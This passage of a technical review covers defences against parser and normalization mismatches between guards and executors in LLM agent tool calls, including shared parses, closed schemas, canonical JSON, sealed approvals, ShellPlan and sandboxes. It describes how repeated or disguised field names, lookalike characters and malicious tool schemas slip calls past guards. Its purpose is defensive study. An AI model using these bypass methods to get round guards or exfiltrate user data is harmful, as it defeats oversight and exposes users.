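Application developers add further changes when they repair malformed calls. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system for engineering simulations, reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next occasionally encoded its arguments as JSON twice. The system's tools now keep decoding until they reach the real arguments, so a guard that decoded only once would miss them. Ronacher, a programmer who examined Claude Code's client, found that it also repairs calls by accepting alternative parameter names, converting types, repairing Unicode and removing unknown fields. A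 guard that runs before these repairs would likewise miss the arguments the tool finally receives.

Such changes are easy to mistake for the model's own errors. In the working sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an analysis of the recorded conversations attributed 95.1% of failures to the model, although the software between the model and the program had caused more than half. Researchers need the text the model wrote, before other software changes it, to measure how faithfully the model copies.

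### How much do 25 trials show?

When n trials produce no successes, the upper end of the 95% interval that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz use is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For n = 25, this gives an upper limit of 13.3%, so seeing no cases in 25 trials doesn't rule out a behaviour that occurs one time in ten. If a model repeated a field name in 1% of its calls, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no repeats in 25 trials. An attacker whose page led to 100 such calls would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Pooling the 195 trials with raw text lowers the upper limit to about 2%, but that treats three models and several wordings as one sample.

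The interval also covers only repeated runs of the same prompt, and a different prompt can give a very different rate. Qwen3.5-9B carried the escaped value into nine of 25 calls (interval 20–56%) when the document contained 12 unusual forms, but into 24 of 25 (80–99%) when the escaped value was the only one.

More trials with the same prompt wouldn't have revealed this. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) found a similar limit when models extracted facts from hospital notes. Agreement between different prompts was 0.70 with 150 notes and 0.65 with 5,000, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

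Repeated trials are still necessary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single test of whether Llama 3.1 8B would refuse a request matched the majority result of 20 tests only 92.5% of the time. The statistical method also matters when comparing prompts on small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that most methods for paired yes-or-no scores give unreliable intervals in that case. The contrast between Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B is too large for the choice of method to matter much, but it comes from one pair of documents.

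A single document is enough to show that models sometimes copy disguised names into JSON text, but it can't rule out that they would write such names into the call itself, because a real attacker can keep revising a document until one version works.

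## Which defences close the gap, and what do they cost?

A canonicalization gap closes when the executor acts on the same reading that the guard approved. If developers can't ensure that, they can still have the operating system limit what a misread command does. The main drawbacks of these defences for users are blocked work, extra approval prompts and waiting time.

### Cleaning text before the check

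The usual rule for text is to canonicalize it before checking it, but Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* warns that normalization can't remove every alternate spelling.

Developers still make the mistake of checking input before canonicalizing it. A July 2026 advisory, filed under MITRE's category for this mistake, concerns Auth.js, a library that handles sign-in for websites. The library's default code validated an email address before normalizing it, so a lookalike of the @ sign could get past the check.

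A stricter rule is to reject any input x for which f(x) ≠ x, where f is the canonicalizing function, so that nothing changes between the check and the use. Spotify's second-pass test was a milder version of this rule. The rule suits names, because a person can pick another one, but it would reject a lot of ordinary writing in chat messages and documents, so the guard usually has to convert free text instead.

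Some of the best measurements of conversion come from detectors of AI-written text. Like guard models, these detectors receive different tokens when a text contains invisible or lookalike characters, although the text looks the same to a human reader. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors. They set each one to flag about 1% of unaltered human documents as AI-written, then inserted zero-width characters into the human documents. One detector, which scores how predictable a text is, then wrongly flagged 98.5% of them. Cleaning the text reduced that rate to 1.0%.

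The program cleaned the text by removing zero-width characters, replacing lookalike letters using a table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC. It restored 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters to their original bytes.

Unicode's full table of confusables, which has 1,861 entries that map to ASCII, did worse than the short one:

| Result | 47-pair table | Full Unicode table |
|---|---|---|
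| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Clean documents rewritten | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors with more false accusations on clean text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full table caught more disguised text but damaged more legitimate text. For example, it can turn a lookalike of capital I into a lower-case l. The test favoured the short table, though, because Shill and Nandi matched it to the substitutions in their test data. An attacker who knew the short table could choose characters it doesn't cover.

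Cleaning also did not help against synonym substitution. Replacing about a fifth of the words cut one detector's success rate from 74% to 30%, and no canonical form would restore the original words.

### Cleaning the training data can backfire

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to clean a classifier's training data as well as the text it checks in use. They trained versions of a detector on raw or normalized text, then ran each on raw or normalized text. The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each version caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. It leaves out four versions with an extra component that didn't help.

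| Training text | Text in use | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% |

One of the training sets contained many texts in both original and disguised versions. Normalization turned some of the disguised versions back into the originals, and deduplication then removed them. This eliminated 35.4% of the rows in a sample, and the model lost its examples of disguised text. When its input wasn't normalized, a model trained this way caught 11.05% of texts with lookalike letters and 1.12% of texts with zero-width characters. The model trained on raw text and given normalized input caught 96.98% of both.

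The two best combinations are about two points apart, but three training runs of a single configuration differed by 10.68 points, so the evidence that normalized training does harm by itself is fairly weak. The evidence that a mismatch between training and deployment does harm is much stronger, so a classifier trained only on normalized text needs the same normalization applied to its inputs in deployment.

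### The cost to multilingual users

Both studies used only English, where this cleaning loses very little. The pipeline of Mady and colleagues turns Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes into Latin letters and strips combining marks. Those rules would leave Russian words in a mix of two alphabets and turn the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). The pipeline also deletes every invisible format character, including the joiners that Persian and Sinhala need. Mady and colleagues leave open whether their method works for non-Latin scripts.

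Translation has a related problem. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a multilingual guard that uses machine translation as part of its normalization, and acknowledges that translation may lose a harmful request's meaning in languages with little training data or in messages that mix languages. Speakers of those languages would then get weaker protection. The guard also has no separate step for lookalike letters.

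An application can avoid much of the damage by keeping the original text for display and execution and giving the cleaned copy only to the guard. The guard must then check both versions, because the executor will act on the original. This adds a second check and probably some false alarms.

The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text, so a guard can reserve the K forms (NFKC and NFKD) for identifiers. It can then check a tool's name strictly while being more lenient with other text, such as the text of a letter the tool is meant to send.

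Cleaning can also reveal an instruction that an earlier check missed. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until it is reclassified. If a later component cleans the text again, the earlier approval no longer covers it.

### Five defences for tool calls

A tool call has structure as well as text, so cleaning its characters isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared five defences against an attacker who knows which one is in place:

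- **Schema validation.** The guard checks that the call fits the tool's declared fields and types.
- **Provider strict mode.** The model's provider uses constrained decoding so that the model can write only calls that fit the schema.
- **Comparing two parsers.** The guard parses the call with two parsers and rejects it if the results differ.
- **Parsing at the guard.** The guard parses and checks the call, then forwards the original bytes.
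- **A shared parse.** One parser reads the call, and both the guard and the executor use the resulting object.

One test ran four of the defences on nine inputs built for particular pairs of guard and executor. Another used 7,412 inputs, generated by combining changes to names, values and numbers, with a guard that keeps the first of two repeated names and a Python executor that keeps the last.

| Defence | Prepared attacks that worked | Crafted inputs that ran the attacker's action |
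|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 361 |
| Schema validation | 9 of 9 | 352 |
| Comparing two settings of one parser | 3 of 9 | not reported |
| Comparing two different parsers | 1 of 9 | not reported |
| Parsing at the guard, forwarding the bytes | 9 of 9 | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 of 9 | 0 |

Without a defence, only 361 of the 7,412 inputs were harmful to this pair, so the defences are best compared on those. Schema validation stopped only nine, because nearly all of the 361 fitted the schema. Forwarding the original bytes stopped none, because the executor parsed them again in its own way.

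Comparing two parsers catches an attack only if they disagree about the input. Two settings of Python's parser disagreed about repeated names, but both treated a name followed by a null character as a separate name. The guard caught the null-character attack only when its second parser was the Go library that the executor used. Neither comparison caught the attack with an escaped letter, because the guard's rule searched the raw text.

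Strict mode addresses disagreements over omitted optional fields. It controls only what the model writes, so it does not protect against a gateway that edits the call later or a malicious server that writes the schema.

The shared parse works regardless of the test inputs because the guard and executor use the same reading of the call. With forwarded bytes, the guard checks g(x) and the executor computes e(x), so their readings can differ. With a shared parse, a parser p produces y = p(x), the guard checks P(y), and the executor runs y. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also tried six pairings of guard and executor, and nothing got through. The defence blocked none of 1,120 ordinary model-written calls.

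Besides parsing once, the full design parses any JSON text inside an argument, fills in default values and drops every field that the approved schema doesn't declare. Without the step that drops fields, 48 of the crafted inputs worked on one executor. Without the step that parses JSON text, up to 148 worked when they were placed inside a string.

Their implementation doesn't check types, and it can't handle schemas that offer alternative forms of a field. It parses JSON text only in arguments marked in the schema, which an operator would have to find and mark by hand. The protection also ends at the tool. If the tool inserts an argument into a shell command, the shell will interpret it again.

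Developers who can't restructure their software can at least use a stricter parser. Go's newer JSON package, when set to refuse unknown names, rejected all 22 of the researchers' inputs with repeated or disguised names. Switching parsers takes little work, but it doesn't help a filter that searches the raw text.

### Closing the schema

Tool schemas usually accept undeclared fields. Setting JSON Schema's additionalProperties option to false makes the validator reject any call that contains one.

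An open schema, which allows fields it doesn't list, is easy for a malicious tool server to exploit. A test server imitated a known tool and declared one extra field, which models filled with the user's private data. The guard missed this because it checked only the fields in its approved copy of the schema. Closing that copy was enough to stop this, and the guard then denied all 207 calls that carried the extra field in the two main experiments.

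The shared parse handled the same situation by removing the field. The attacker's server rejected the call because its schema required that field. The user saw an error, and no data leaked.

These defences need maintenance. When an honest server adds a field in an update, a closed schema blocks the new calls, and a guard that drops undeclared fields removes the new information. Either way, the tool may not work properly until someone reviews the new schema. That review is useful, but someone has to do it for every tool that changes.

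### Canonical JSON

If the guard and the tool run in the same process, the guard can pass its parsed object to the tool. If the guard runs in a gateway and the executor runs on another machine, the gateway must send the call as bytes, and the executor must parse it again. The second parse is safe only if there is just one way to parse those bytes.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define such a form. Their main purpose was to let programs sign JSON data, since a signature fails if two programs write the same data differently. The rules are short:

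- An object may not repeat a name.
- Names appear in a fixed order at every level, but lists keep their original order.
- There are no spaces between elements.
- Each character has one spelling, so a writer can't choose between a plain letter and an escape.
- Numbers must fit the 64-bit floating-point format and appear as JavaScript would write them. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing longer integers as strings.
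- Lone surrogates, NaN and infinity cause an error.

For example, a call might arrive as

`{ "count": 12.0, "action": "read" }`

and leave as

`{"action":"read","count":12}`.

Canonical JSON doesn't normalize Unicode. Rundgren and colleagues require every component to preserve strings exactly, so Å written as one code point remains different from Å written as two. This is sensible for a message format, because changing a file's name in transit could make the call open another file. But the guard still has to compare names by the file system's rules.

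The scheme also accepts an object that contains both "amount" and "Amount", because these are different names. An executor that ignores case could still confuse them. The guard therefore needs to drop undeclared fields before it writes the canonical form. RFC 8785 is informational and isn't on the internet standards track, so adoption is voluntary.

### Sealing the approved call

A canonical call can still change on the way to the executor. In the design by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the guard adds a seal, a code computed from the call, its unique ID and a secret key shared with the executor. The executor checks the seal before it parses anything, and runs the call only under that ID. It also seals the result so that nobody can attach a false answer to the call.

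In tests without the seal, repeated names inserted between the guard and the executor took effect on five of six executors, and forged results reached the model. With the seal, neither attack worked. The seal doesn't protect against someone who has the key. An attacker can also resend an identical sealed call within the permitted time, unless the executor keeps a record of the calls it has already run.

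The guard has to seal the canonical version of what it approved, because a seal over the original bytes would only show that both programs received the same ambiguous text.

With sealed canonical calls, the executor can also record the exact bytes it ran next to the call's ID, so a reviewer can compare them with the approved bytes without working out how any component parsed them. Even in systems that still parse twice, logging what the executor received would have exposed every attack that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built.

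The same idea applies to approvals by people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested attacks that begin after a person has approved something, such as changing the arguments or reusing the approval. These attacks always succeeded against approvals that didn't name the exact effect. Asking the user for a one-time code didn't prevent a change of arguments, because the code isn't tied to the call it unlocks. The strongest design binds the approval to the effect, and it stopped all four attacks of this kind. But a simulated approver still sometimes missed a changed recipient in a new request, and binding can't correct that.

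An approval can be bound to more than the call. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The call is the same, but the system's state has changed, so the approval lapses. *Agenra* (2026) makes each approval valid for only one attempt, even if the tool fails. That prevents reuse, but the system has to ask the user again after an ordinary error.

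### ShellPlan: one plan, no second reading

A canonical form is much harder to define for shell commands. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a standard description of agents' actions and requires actions with equivalent effects to have the same description. This is achievable for a payment with a recipient and an amount, but not for arbitrary commands, because no general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing.

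Li's ShellPlan has a more limited goal. It doesn't try to recognize equivalent commands. It makes sure that the command it checks is the one that runs, in five steps:

1. It compiles the command's text once into a plan, a tree of programs with their arguments and redirections. It supports only part of Bash and refers anything else to the user.
2. It checks every program in the plan against the policy, including programs in embedded commands.
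3. It checks each program's arguments against a list of permitted options. A program that can write to a second file, for example, may receive only one file name.
4. It expands variables and file patterns itself, and checks the resulting arguments again.
5. It starts the programs directly through the operating system. No shell ever receives the text.

ShellPlan thus computes a plan P from the command string, checks P and runs P, which is the shared parse applied to commands.

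Li proves two theorems about the design. The first concerns interpretation. If ShellPlan refuses a command, no part of it runs. If ShellPlan accepts the command, it gives no part of the string to a shell and starts only programs that passed its checks, apart from a few fixed read-only tests of its own.

The second theorem limits the effects, but only for plans in which ShellPlan has a specification for every program. Such a plan can write only to permitted redirection targets, temporary files for sorting and Git's own index. This theorem needs two assumptions:

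- Programs and settings outside the workspace are trustworthy, and the attacker controls only files inside the workspace and text that the agent reads.
- Each specified program behaves as its specification describes. It interprets its options in the expected way and has no unlisted means of writing files or starting other programs.

A proof about ShellPlan can't establish the second assumption, which concerns other people's programs, so Li tested it. The specifications matched the real programs on whether each of 1,213 options takes the next word as its value. An earlier version had nine mismatches. In 765 runs with permitted Git settings, Git started no unexpected program.

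The guarantee doesn't cover programs without a specification. When Li used a policy that also permitted a testing tool, 44 of 398 accepted commands had effects that a read-only policy would forbid, and all 44 ran tests. A project's tests are code, so a gate that lets an agent run them can't determine their effects in advance.

### What ShellPlan stops and what it blocks

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack cases that Li had used against eight coding agents. Li wrote both the tests and the defence, and improved the defence between rounds of testing. Two audits found 14 security flaws in it. In a third, none of 21 working attacks succeeded with file writing switched off, though Li documents one remaining weakness in how ShellPlan protects repository metadata when writing is on. The result on the 4,174 cases shows that the design can handle a wide range of known problems, but outside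 researchers may well find others, as they may with the shared parse, which its designers also tested themselves.

Li then compared four arrangements in working agents. Ten models each attempted nine tasks containing an attack and ten harmless ones. No one was available to approve commands, so any command that needed approval failed.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Median checking time per task |
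|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | none |
| One existing agent's gate | 56 of 90 | 84 of 100 | 2.11 ms |
| LLM judge | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan was the safest and fastest of the three gates, but it blocked the most useful work. Most of the loss came from the four smaller models, which completed 33 of 40 harmless tasks without a gate and 18 with ShellPlan. The six strongest models dropped from 60 of 60 to 56. A strong model usually rewrites a refused command in a simpler form, while a smaller one often gets stuck.

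The drop from 93 to 74 may overstate the effect on daily use. Four of the ten harmless tasks were designed to need shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and in real use a person could approve a refused command. Of 161 ordinary read-only commands, ShellPlan referred only 12 (7.45%) to the user. It allowed none of 316 commands that weren't read-only, while the gates that referred fewer than 4% allowed at least 12 of them.

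ShellPlan performed less well on recorded sessions from some agents. In one collection it accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps, but in another it accepted none of 108. Every command in the second collection began by changing to the project folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li considers this fixable. Until it is fixed, anyone using such an agent would have to approve every command, and people who do that soon stop reading the commands they approve.

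Running commands without a shell can also produce wrong results. ShellPlan's output matched Bash's exactly on 343 commands from recorded sessions. In another set of 1,523 commands, it accepted 434, and one of those printed the wrong text because ShellPlan handles an embedded command's input differently than Bash does. Nothing forbidden happened, but an agent could have acted on the wrong output.

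### Using another model as the judge

An LLM judge is a guard model that reads a proposed command and decides whether to allow it. It needs no list of programs or options. In Li's comparison, it allowed 87 harmless tasks to be completed, more than ShellPlan did.

The judge also missed six attacks and took about six seconds per task, roughly 4,700 times as long as ShellPlan. The 95% intervals for the two attack rates overlap slightly (3.1–13.8% for the judge and 0–4.1% for ShellPlan), so the true difference could be small. More importantly, the judge doesn't close the gap, because the shell interprets the command separately after the judge approves it. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't remove that second interpretation.

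*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar speed difference for business tools. Their system uses a language model once, to turn a written policy into fixed rules, and then checks each call in microseconds. Their version of a guard that consults a model during the conversation increased average running time by 74%.

Fixed rules blocked useful work here too. On a set of banking tasks, the rules of Yu and colleagues reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to none, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, the interval for that loss includes zero. In one case, though, the rules clearly blocked a legitimate payment. The user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. To stop fraudulent payments, the rules permit payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before.

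### Confinement by the operating system

An operating-system sandbox blocks a program's attempt to write to a forbidden place, whatever spelling or program led to the attempt. In Li's tests, one agent's read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 33 attacks from public advisories, all 28 attacks that targeted project files, and the program-behavior cases. Li measured only file changes, so these results don't cover programs that read private files or send data elsewhere.

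A read-only sandbox is too strict for most coding, because the agent has to edit files. When set to allow writing inside the project, the sandbox still blocked changes outside it and protected all eight Git metadata files that Li targeted. It allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files, as designed. The operating system can't distinguish a requested edit from an unwanted deletion if both are inside the permitted folder. With writing enabled, ShellPlan allowed two to four of the same 20 changes, depending on the policy.

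The two defences therefore cover different mistakes, and a developer can use both as long as neither disables the other. For this reason, ShellPlan leaves the sandbox's settings alone, unlike the agent in Li's study whose approval rules disabled its sandbox. The sandbox also has to cover the agent's own software. In one case Li found, an agent started an outside program before the model had proposed any command, so a command gate had nothing to check.
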